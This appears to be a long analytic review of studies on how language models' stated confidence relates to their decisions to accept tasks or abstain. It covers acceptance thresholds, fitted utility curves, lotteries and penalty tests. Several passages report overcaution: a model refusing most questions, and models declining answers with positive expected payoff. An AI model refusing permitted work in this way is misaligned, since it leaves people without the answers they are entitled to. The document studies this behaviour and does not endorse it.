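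The result is more informative for models that accept some contracts and decline others at the same level of profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may be such a model, since it was accepting roughly half of its contracts by the fifth offer. Suppose a model states 85% for twenty offers in one group and accepts only ten of them. Any threshold will misclassify ten of those decisions. So for a model that accepts some contracts and declines others, a score near 1 would mean that the stated number nearly determines the decision. The same score is very weak evidence of this for a model that accepts nearly everything.

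### Fitting and averaging

Barkan and colleagues scored each threshold on the same decisions they used to choose it, which raises the score. Suppose a group contains four offers with different stated probabilities, and the model accepts two at random. The best threshold still predicts 71% of the decisions on average, although the stated probabilities carry no information and a constant guess predicts 50%. With 200 offers and half of them accepted at random, the average is about 54%. The average is lower still if the model often repeats the same few percentages, because a threshold cannot separate offers with the same stated probability.

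The bias is therefore serious only in small groups, but some of the groups in this experiment are tiny. A model can have a profit of $8 only before the ninth contract, after accepting and solving the first eight. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable problems, so the group with that profit should contain at most two offers. If it contains one, some threshold is certain to predict the model's decision correctly. Fitting the thresholds on half of the sequences and scoring them on the other half would remove the bias.

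How much the small groups affect the score depends on how it is averaged. The researchers describe the score both as an average over levels of profit and as the fraction of all decisions that the thresholds predict. These are equal only if each group is weighted by its number of decisions. If the thresholds predict 90% of 400 decisions in one group and both decisions in a group of two, the unweighted average is 95%, but the share of all decisions is about 90%. The error bars show how much scores vary between levels of profit, so they do not correct for either problem.

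Grouping offers by profit alone could also make the score too low. A model at zero profit may be looking at its first contract, or at its ninth after four wins and four losses. If it became more cautious in between, a single threshold for both situations will misclassify some decisions that were consistent when the model made them. A model that planned ahead might also accept early contracts at lower probabilities, because only an accepted contract gives it feedback. High scores despite this mixing count in favour of the researchers' conclusion, at least for the models that did not accept or decline nearly everything.

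### What one pair of stakes can show

Every contract in the experiment had the same reward and penalty, so the test cannot distinguish a sensible threshold from a strange one. A model that accepts every contract when its estimated chance of success is above 20% scores as well as one that uses a 90% threshold. With the 20% threshold, the model would accept a contract when its estimated chance of success is 30%, which implies an expected loss of $0.40.

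Expected utility theory permits this if the model is risk-seeking. The researchers' second condition does not rule it out either, because any set of thresholds strictly between 0% and 100% fits some utility function that rises with profit. A stricter test would be to raise the penalty and check whether the threshold rises with it.

### Other comparisons of confidence with decisions

Other studies have found a much looser link between confidence and decisions, partly because they measured confidence separately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to decline. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they asked the same questions again and let it decline.

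GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, so its decisions varied enough to test whether they depended on its confidence. Confidence predicted declining far better than the difficulty of the question did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, but the change around that point was gradual. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, whereas a strict threshold would produce a jump from always declining to always answering.

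The 77% level partly reflects the prompt, which told the model that "It's better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. The gradual change is harder to compare with the contract results because GPT-4o was not shown a number when it chose, no money was at stake, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve instead of counting correct predictions. The study still shows that a model can take its confidence into account without following a sharp rule.

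Moon compared decisions with stated confidence more directly. The prompt told each model to answer only if its chance of being correct was above a given threshold, between 75% and 99%. The model also answered without the option to decline, and in a separate turn it stated its confidence in that answer. Moon then measured how much more often the model chose to answer when its stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that followed its stated confidence perfectly would show a difference of 100 percentage points. The average difference was 6 points across ten versions of four small models.

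This is consistent with a score near 1 on the contract test, because Moon measured agreement with a threshold set by the prompt, while Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold that best fitted the model's decisions. For example, a model might always answer when its stated confidence is above 50%, whatever the prompt requires, and never state a confidence below 60%. It would answer every question, so it would show no difference on Moon's measure but score perfectly on Barkan and colleagues' test. Moon also found that most of the models' stated confidence was near the top of the scale, which left little variation for their decisions to follow.

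### The tasks and models tested

The choice of problems limits what the experiment can show about harder decisions. It used only problems that all the models had solved or all had failed, which excluded most problems that a model might solve half the time. Those problems are the hardest to decide on, and a model's decision is most likely to vary from one occasion to the next, so a model might look less consistent on them.

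The selection of problems also affects the profits. Even the weakest model could solve the solvable problems, so they were probably easy for the strongest ones. Some of the unsolvable problems may have unclear instructions or faulty tests, which a model could not foresee from reading the task. These features should not create a false threshold, but they make the experiment a poor predictor of how much a model would earn on ordinary programming work.

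The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and the researchers ran them without hidden reasoning. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with tasks too long for a model to complete during hidden reasoning, which would allow reasoning models to think before deciding. Neither this version nor a rerun on later models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

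Later models might behave differently because their estimates have changed. In *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own work, and a model that did this before starting would tend to turn down contracts it could complete. But on a task based on the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly and still estimated scores of around 70%. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

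## What the acceptance thresholds say about utility and risk aversion

Barkan and colleagues also used the thresholds to estimate a utility function for each model. They found that every function increased with profit and was risk averse. Both findings are weaker than they sound, because almost any set of thresholds would produce the first, and the second only restates that the thresholds were above one half.

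### From a threshold to a utility function

Suppose a model has a profit of *w* dollars when it receives an offer. Accepting takes it to *w* + 1 or *w* − 1, and declining leaves it at *w*. If its acceptance threshold at that profit is *t*, it is indifferent to a contract with a stated probability of exactly *t*, so

*t*·*u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*)·*u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. The threshold at a profit of 0 then gives *u*(−1), the threshold at a profit of 1 gives *u*(2), and so on in both directions.

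Suppose an agent has a threshold of 0.75 at every profit. At a profit of 0, the equation is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is −3. At a profit of 1, the equation is 0.75 × *u*(2) + 0.25 × 0 = 1, so *u*(2) is 1.33.

| Profit | −$3 | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −39 | −12 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.44 |

Barkan and colleagues then estimated each model's absolute risk aversion, −*u*″(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), which is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as profit rises. It is zero where the utility curve is straight and positive where the curve flattens. The estimates were positive at every profit for every model. For most models, they were roughly constant at profits of −$2 and above, and lower at profits below −$2.

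The researchers compare this drop to a weak form of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They seek risk when they are losing, whereas the models only became less averse to risk.

### Why the curve always rises

Rearranging the indifference equation gives

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = [(1 − *t*)/*t*] × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)].

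Each step in utility is therefore the previous step multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*. That ratio is positive for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and the step from 0 to 1 is positive by choice of scale, so every step is positive, even if the threshold differs at every profit. For example, a threshold of 0.75 makes each step a third of the one before, while a threshold of 0.2 makes it four times as large. The lower threshold describes an agent that likes risk, but the utility curve still rises.

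The evidence that the models choose coherently is how well the thresholds predict their decisions. The rising utility curves are not independent evidence of rationality, because a model that accepted contracts by tossing a coin would also have a best-fitting threshold, and its curve would rise as long as that threshold was not 0 or 1.

The risk-aversion estimates add nothing to the thresholds either. A standard way to approximate the derivatives is by central differences, which take the slope as half of *u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w* − 1) and the curvature as *u*(*w* + 1) − 2*u*(*w*) + *u*(*w* − 1). If the step below *w* is *d*, the step above it is *d*(1 − *t*)/*t*. The slope is then *d*/(2*t*) and the curvature is −*d*(2*t* − 1)/*t*, so measured risk aversion is

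4*t* − 2.

The measure of risk aversion is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.75. It was positive at every profit, so the thresholds were all above 0.5, and it was lower for profits below −$2, so the thresholds were lower there. For example, a fall in the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 would reduce the measure from 1.0 to 0.6.

Overconfidence alone can make a model look risk averse, because the threshold that separates accepted offers from declined ones has to fall within the range of probabilities the model states. If a model never states less than 60%, its threshold will be above 60% even if it declines only tasks it has little chance of completing.

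When a model accepts nearly everything, the data barely constrain its threshold. If its stated confidence is never below 80% and it always accepts, every threshold from 0 to 0.8 fits its decisions perfectly, so its risk aversion could be anywhere from −2 to 1.2. Barkan and colleagues do not report how they chose between equally good thresholds.

Small differences in the threshold also compound as the calculation moves away from zero. In the invented set of ten offers above, thresholds of 78% and 86% fitted equally well. If the same threshold applies at every profit, the utility of losing $3 is about −61 at 78% and about −276 at 86%.

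The researchers also point to a simpler sign of risk aversion. As the contracts went on, many large models cut their acceptance rates much more than their stated probabilities. Suppose a model's estimates for ten contracts run from 72% to 90% in steps of two points. With a threshold of 75%, it accepts eight. If it lowers every estimate by eight points, it accepts only four. With a threshold of 50%, it would accept all ten both times. A large drop in acceptance therefore suggests a threshold well above 50%, although the threshold may also have risen during the run, since the prompt included an instruction to be more judicious after failures.

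### Risking a dollar for any prize

The agent with a threshold of 0.75 values each dollar a third as much as the one before, so the utility it gains from winning is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.5. Losing a dollar lowers its utility by 3. An even chance of losing $1 or winning $1 million therefore has an expected utility of about ½ × 1.5 − ½ × 3, or −0.75. The agent would decline this bet, even if the prize were larger.

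The same is true of any agent with a constant threshold of two thirds or more. An agent with a threshold of 0.6 would risk $1 on even odds to win $2, but would not risk $2 on even odds for any prize.

The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind, his calibration theorem, in 2000. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar less as they get richer. If they would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down any bet with an even chance of losing $100, however much they could win. Refusing the small bet means that the next $11 are worth no more to them than the last $10. An extra dollar therefore loses at least one eleventh of its value each time they become $21 richer. After they gain about $1,050, it is worth less than 1% of what it was worth at the start.

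Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse to risk $100 for an even chance of a fortune. Rabin's theorem therefore suggests that curved utility of wealth is not why people refuse small bets. Other theories do not necessarily avoid the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a wide range of them.

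The contract experiment covered only profits from −$8 to $8, so the models' thresholds might be lower at higher profits, but that would not make the implied utility curve much more plausible. If the agent with a threshold of 0.75 became risk neutral once its profit reached $9, it would still need a prize of about $9,850 to accept a coin flip that could lose it $1. A threshold that high on one-dollar contracts probably has some cause other than curved utility.

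### Other reasons for a high threshold

One possible cause of a 0.75 threshold is the prompt's advice to decline when not confident, since a model may interpret "confident" as meaning about a 75% chance of success. Kumaran and colleagues gave models a scale for rating their answers that labeled 50–60% "Better than even" and 70–80% "Very good chance". A model that interprets "confident" as "very good chance" would have a threshold of about 0.7, even if it valued every dollar equally.

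Models do not always respond to such instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) added a sentence telling models to avoid a penalty by using their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, but their abstention rates hardly changed. This is weak evidence about whether the contract prompt raised the thresholds, because the models were not told to be more cautious.

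A model might also discount its own estimates. If it states a 75% chance of success but acts as though the chance were 50%, it is indifferent between accepting and declining, because a 50% chance breaks even on average. With 0.5 in the indifference equation, the utility function is linear and risk aversion is zero. The models had reason to discount their estimates, because they saw many of their accepted contracts fail. Their average stated probabilities stayed above 50% to the end, even as many of the models came to accept far fewer contracts.

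Another possibility is loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. If a model weights a lost dollar λ times as heavily as a gained one and judges each contract as a gain or loss from its current profit, its threshold on equal stakes is λ/(1 + λ), or 0.75 when λ is 3. Unlike the agent with curved utility, a model with a λ of 3 would accept an even chance of losing $1 or winning anything above $3.

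In tests with known odds, models show much less loss aversion than this. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) had nine models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. On a one-dollar contract, these values would give thresholds of 47% to 61%. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between $0 and a coin flip that could win or lose money, which is much like declining or accepting a contract. The Qwen3 reasoning models had a λ of about 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

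The contract data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each has one adjustable quantity that can produce any threshold above 0.5: the curvature of utility, the meaning of "confident", the size of the discount, or λ. Helzner found a similar problem in simulated choices, where different combinations of beliefs and utilities explained the same decisions about equally well. The table shows how the explanations' predictions would differ in other tests for a model with a threshold of 0.75 in the contract experiment.

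| Explanation | Threshold on its own tasks without the advice to decline | Accepts a known 60% chance to win $1 or else lose $1 | Accepts a known 50% chance to win $10 or else lose $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | 0.75 | no | no |
| Following the advice | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Discounting its own estimates | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| Loss aversion (λ = 3) | 0.75 | no | yes |

Barkan and colleagues ran none of these tests. A model could also be cautious for several of these reasons at once.

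The results count against one simple form of loss aversion. If a model measured gains and losses from its starting profit of $0, a one-dollar contract could lead to either a gain or a loss only when its profit was exactly $0 before the offer. At a profit of $5, both outcomes would leave it above $0, so the threshold should be 0.5. But estimated risk aversion was positive at every profit level and, for most models, roughly constant from −$2 up.

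The lower thresholds below −$2 are harder to interpret. The models may have become more willing to take risks after losing money. Or they may have lowered their stated probabilities after several failures while continuing to accept the same kinds of contract, which would lower the fitted threshold even if their attitude to risk had not changed. Few runs reach large losses, so some of the drop could be noise.

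### When more contracts are still to come

The indifference equation treats each contract as the last, although only the ninth contract is. For the first eight, a model that plans ahead would also consider how accepting might affect its later decisions.

Later contracts don't affect the decisions of an agent with a constant threshold unless it learns something from earlier ones, because its profit so far never affects what it accepts. They can affect other agents, such as one that dislikes finishing the run below $0. At a profit of $3, one more failure would leave it with $2, but several could take it below zero, so it might decline a contract that it would accept if no others followed. This possibility also weakens the evidence against loss aversion measured from the starting profit.

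A model might also accept a contract to learn whether it can do the task. Suppose a risk-neutral agent will be offered two contracts of the same kind, knows that it can do either both or neither, and thinks the chance that it can do them is 45%. The first contract alone has an expected payoff of −$0.10, so the one-step equation implies that the agent should decline. But if it accepts and succeeds, it can earn another dollar from the second contract, and if it fails, it can decline the second. The expected payoff of trying the first is therefore −0.10 + 0.45 × 1, or $0.35. With two such contracts, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third, and with nine, if it is above one tenth.

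The real contracts were less informative because each was a different programming problem. A model could learn mainly how far to trust its own estimates. If it accepted contracts partly to learn this, the one-step equation would make it look less risk averse than it was. The effect was probably small, because the models had to reply in one line without hidden reasoning, which left little room for planning.

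### Lotteries with known odds

A model that is told the odds doesn't have to estimate its own ability. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) told models the odds and offered them a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller amount. They varied the sure amount to find the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it was indifferent between the two options. A risk-averse model's certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff.

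In one test with a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a result of about 9.5 means the model preferred the gamble to 9 sure tokens but preferred 10 sure tokens to the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as risk neutral. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested also took the sure amount when its expected value equaled the gamble's.

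The next table shows certainty equivalents for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
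| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Claude Opus 5 was the only model that was clearly risk averse when choosing for itself. That condition is the closer match to the contract experiment, where the model was the contractor. Claude Opus 5 was also much more cautious than the other leading models in realistic scenarios. It was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen, while most models stayed close to risk neutral.

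Some of this caution reflects a difference in what the model values. In one scenario, Opus 5 could choose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the certain 14, and its stated reason was that it did not value independence for its own sake. A calculation that counts each independent decision as a gain would classify this choice as risk averse, but a model that does not value additional independence has no reason to gamble for it.

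Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion", but they excluded it from their analysis because it refused so many questions. It always refused when choosing tokens for itself. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered the refusals. Refusing both options does not show a preference for the sure one, so these results are poor evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

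The trend towards neutrality does not extend to large stakes. With gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payoff for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 10%. With gambles worth $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%.

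Newer models seem closer to risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value and follow it. Most older models also calculated it correctly, but they more often departed from it because of details in the scenario. Earlier GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when prompted to reason before choosing than when prompted only for an answer.

This may explain why *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found risk aversion in all twelve models it tested. The models chose between investments with stated average returns and risks, and had to answer with a single letter. One question offered a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The strength of a model's preference changed when the options were reordered or a clearly worse one was added. The contract experiment also required an immediate answer, so its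 models may have been more cautious than they would have been after working out the expected payoff.

### From known odds to a model's own estimates

The lottery results make curved utility an even less likely cause of high thresholds. In the $10 test, the gamble paid $5 or $15. An agent with the utility curve worked out above and a 75% threshold on one-dollar contracts would prefer a sure $5.64 to this gamble. Claude Sonnet 5, the most cautious model in the test, chose the sure amount only when it reached about $9. The curvature that would explain this choice implies a threshold of only about 52% on a one-dollar contract. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, which may have made the models more risk-neutral.

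Only a few models were tested in both kinds of study. GPT-4.1 was clearly risk averse in the token lottery, but if it values a token like a dollar, the curvature of its utility function implies a threshold of only about 51% on a one-dollar contract. GPT-5.1 was even closer to risk neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84% of Marks and Vollberg's gambles when they had the higher expected value. If these models had thresholds far above 50% on the contracts, a general dislike of risk was probably not the cause.

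A model's attitude to known odds is therefore most useful as a baseline. If the stakes and instructions are the same, and a model maximises expected utility using the probability it states, it should have the same threshold for a lottery as for its own tasks. Suppose it accepts one-dollar lotteries above 52% but tasks only above a stated 75%. Its attitude to gains and losses can explain the first two points above the 50% break-even point. The other 23 must come from something specific to its own tasks, such as discounting its estimates or ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that many people share.

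A model that is risk neutral when it knows the odds may still choose badly on its own tasks, where it may overestimate its chance of success. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested only even odds, and they warn that lottery choices may not predict what models do when they act as agents.

Caution based on a model's own judgements may still be fairly stable across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the danger in a situation and then choose how boldly to act when flying a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. Five models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks, and the researchers left it out when they calculated how closely the orders matched.

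The study is only partly comparable to the contract experiment because the models rated the danger of a situation, not their own chance of success. The cause is also ambiguous in both, because a model that gives high danger ratings but discounts them when it acts would look consistently bold even if it had no particular preference for risk.

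## Whether choices respond when the stakes change

Every contract in Barkan and colleagues' experiment paid $1 and cost $1, so it could show that a model had a threshold but not that the threshold depended on the stakes. Expected utility theory requires it to. Suppose an agent with a profit of *w* can gain *b* by succeeding or lose *c* by failing. Its acceptance threshold *t* satisfies

*t*/(1 − *t*) = [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *c*)] / [*u*(*w* + *b*) − *u*(*w*)].

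The numerator is the utility lost by failing, and the denominator is the utility gained by succeeding. A larger penalty increases the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the threshold has to rise. This holds for any utility function that increases with money, whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking, so no attitude to risk can explain a threshold that stays exactly the same when the penalty goes from 1 to 100.

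How much the threshold for accepting a task rises with the penalty depends on how the agent weighs losses. For a reward of 1 and penalties of 1, 10 and 100, a risk-neutral agent has thresholds of 50%, 91% and 99%. An agent that weights losses three times as heavily as gains has thresholds of 75%, 97% and 99.7%. A model that declines below 75% only because it takes "confident" to mean at least 75% sure would keep the same threshold at all three penalties. Changing the penalty can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the contract results equally well.

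The test's one gap is that a model's threshold may barely move if its score does not affect its utility, or if a loss of 100 lowers its utility hardly more than a loss of 1 does.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varied the penalty for a wrong answer over a thousandfold range in a test called RiskEval. The researchers gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts in many fields). Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *c* points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The models stated their confidence along with their answers rather than in advance.

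With a reward of 1, the break-even probability is *c*/(1 + *c*), so the best decision by the model's own numbers is to answer when its stated confidence *p* is at least that high and to abstain otherwise. RiskEval has two measures of how closely a model keeps to this rule:

- Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the rule.
- Normalised regret is |*p* − *c*/(1 + *c*)| when the decision breaks the rule and 0 when it follows it, averaged over questions. This is the expected payoff lost, divided by 1 + *c* so that large penalties do not swamp small ones.

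Both measures use stated probabilities, so a model can do well on them while being badly wrong about its ability.

The models' average confidence stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, as a coherent agent's should, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. But the models' abstention rates hardly changed either. On the two harder question sets, policy consistency was high for penalties up to about 5 and dropped sharply at 10 and above. The high consistency at low penalties is weak evidence of coherence, since a model that always answers will follow the rule whenever its confidence is above break-even.

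GPT-5-mini's errors were large. At penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 67%. At a penalty of 10, an answer needs a 10/11, or 91%, chance of being correct to break even. If the model gives an answer it rates as 67% likely to be correct, its expected payoff by its own estimate is 0.67 − 0.33 × 10, or −2.63, and its normalised regret is 0.24. At a penalty of 100, the expected payoff falls to −32.33. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions.

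GPT-5-mini did abstain sometimes. If it had answered every question at an average confidence of 67%, its normalised regret would have been at least 0.24, but the reported figure is 0.16. However, a larger penalty did little to make it abstain more often.

Normalised regret can make an overconfident model look better than it is. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret on Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.025, but its actual losses were much larger than GPT-5-mini's. Its regret was low because its stated confidence averaged 94%, so by its own estimate it was never far below break-even.

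### Other tests of the penalty

The RiskEval prompt may have encouraged models to answer, because it asked them to "provide your best answer" and did not tell them to maximise their score. Another version told models to abstain when they were not confident enough. This made little difference, but the prompt still contained the request for a best answer.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) avoided part of this problem by asking models to maximise their expected score. They tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages a loss of 9.1 points per question, compared with zero for one that always declines. Reasoning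 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were no better, and some were among the least responsive.

Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In support, they found that small models learned to decline when training penalised their errors. This shows that a different reward can teach models to decline, but not that the usual reward removed this behaviour from the larger models.

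Models may react more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for being wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for saying "I don't know". Whenever it declined, they made it guess to see whether it would have been correct. GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points lifts the break-even probability from 70% to 99.4%, but the model still withheld only 47%.

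When the researchers instead kept the penalty at 1 and raised the reward for declining to 40, the share rose to 78%. GPT-5 mini was responding to the payoffs, but maximizing expected utility would have meant declining every question, because the reward for declining was 40 times the reward for a correct answer. It still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

### Imposing the best rule on the models' own numbers

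The RiskEval researchers also calculated what the models would have earned by following the best rule for their stated confidence, which is to keep an answer if that confidence is at least *c*/(1 + *c*) and abstain otherwise. The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The payoffs depend on whether answers were actually correct, and are again divided by 1 + *c*.

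| Model | Average stated confidence | Payoff from its own decisions | Payoff with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The formula reduced every model's losses. GPT-5-mini's fell by 84%, as its payoff on this scale rose from −0.537 to −0.087. At a penalty of 10, that means losing about 1 point per question instead of 5.9. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they did not use in their decisions.

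But all ten models still lost points on average, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the formula made it abstain almost every time. The formula makes decisions consistent with the models' probabilities but cannot correct those probabilities, so the remaining losses came from wrong answers that the models had rated above break-even. At a penalty of 100, one such answer cancels out 100 correct ones.

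The formula did slightly better where the models knew more. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, three models ended just above zero, the best at 0.007. On GSM8K the models were rarely wrong, so the formula changed little. It made GPT-5-nano slightly worse because that model's answers were nearly always correct but its stated confidence averaged 81%, so the formula discarded many of them.

### The same payoffs in a bare gamble

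In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024: larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible.

In one condition, correct answers and refusals both scored 0, while a wrong answer lost 1 point. Refusing was therefore the best choice unless the model was certain, but on GPQA questions the models refused only 6–42% of the time. In the opposite condition, where a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost nothing, they still refused some questions.

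Wu and colleagues then removed the questions. They told the models, in 100 wordings, that one of four boxes held a prize, and offered the same payoffs for opening a box or walking away. With nothing to gain, the models now refused to open a box 93–99% of the time.

The researchers concluded that the models had the necessary skills but did not combine them. To decide well, a model has to answer the question, estimate the chance that its answer is right, and compare the expected payoffs. The gamble requires only the last step, which the models could usually do.

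However, the gamble also removes overconfidence as a factor, because each box has a known 25% chance of holding the prize. Opening one when there is nothing to gain loses 0.75 points on average, while a model that is 95% sure of an exam answer expects to lose only 0.05 by giving it. Some of the gap between the two tests may therefore come from inflated confidence rather than from a difference in how well models compare payoffs.

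Moon came closer to separating these causes by supplying the probability. He showed small open models an answer they had given earlier, told them the chance that it was correct, and instructed them to abstain if that chance was below a threshold. With a stated chance between 60% and 85%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, 12 versions of four models averaged 0.04.

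When Moon gave the same numbers without a question or answer, the average rose to 0.18. For versions of Tulu 3, it rose from at most 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a real question interferes with the calculation. The evidence is limited because the version without a question used only one wording for each combination of numbers. Tulu 3 also weighted its own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so overconfidence may still have contributed.

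### Splitting the decision into steps

If the difficulty lies in combining the skills, using them one at a time should help. Wu and colleagues tried this in two ways. With a stepwise prompt, they told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and then weigh the payoffs in one reply. With prompt chaining, they used a separate prompt for each step and passed the result to the next.

The table gives average scores for the six models. A score of 1 means every answer was correct, and refusing every question scores 0.

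| Prompt | GPQA, gain 1 or lose 8 | GPQA, gain 8 or lose 1 | MedQA, gain 1 or lose 8 | MedQA, gain 8 or lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | −3.661 | 0.410 | −0.619 | 0.797 |
| Stakes stated | −3.471 | 0.400 | −0.573 | 0.793 |
| Stepwise prompt | −3.434 | 0.392 | −0.600 | 0.795 |
| Prompt chaining | −1.312 | 0.364 | −0.162 | 0.762 |

Neither stating the stakes nor listing the steps in one prompt made much difference. Chaining the steps across separate prompts removed most of the loss when errors carried a large penalty, but on both question sets the average stayed below the zero a model would get by always refusing. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern on GPQA. When a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, chaining raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, compared with a prompt that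 only stated the stakes.

GPT-4o's results suggest that chaining made its decisions depend on the penalty. When a wrong answer on GPQA lost 8 points, its score rose from −3.34 with no mention of the stakes to −0.05 with chaining, so it must have refused almost every question. When a wrong answer lost 4 points, the score rose only from −1.42 to −1.12, so it was still answering most questions. The break-even probabilities of being right are 89% and 80%, and many of its confidence estimates probably fell between them. If so, answering at the lower penalty was coherent, but it was still a mistake, because GPT-4o got only about half the questions right and so lost more points than it did at the higher penalty.

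Chaining also made models calculate expected values more often. On GPQA with an 8-point penalty, the share of replies containing the calculation rose from 9% with the stepwise prompt to 50%, and for GPT-4o from 2% to 98%. More frequent calculation cannot explain all of the improvement, since GPT-4o mini's score rose from −4.33 to −0.97 although only 10% of its replies contained the calculation. In some replies, the model refused simply because the penalty looked large. One model was 95% confident but refused because of the 8-point penalty, although answering had an expected payoff of 0.55.

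That kind of caution lowers scores when the penalty for errors is small. With 8 points to gain and 1 to lose, even a random guess among four options is worth 1.25 points on average, so a model should answer every question. Under chaining, the models still refused some, and their scores fell below those of models that had not been told the stakes. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to refuse in such cases. This avoids the loss, but it requires a person to judge beforehand that the stakes are low.

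### Why the contract experiment looked better

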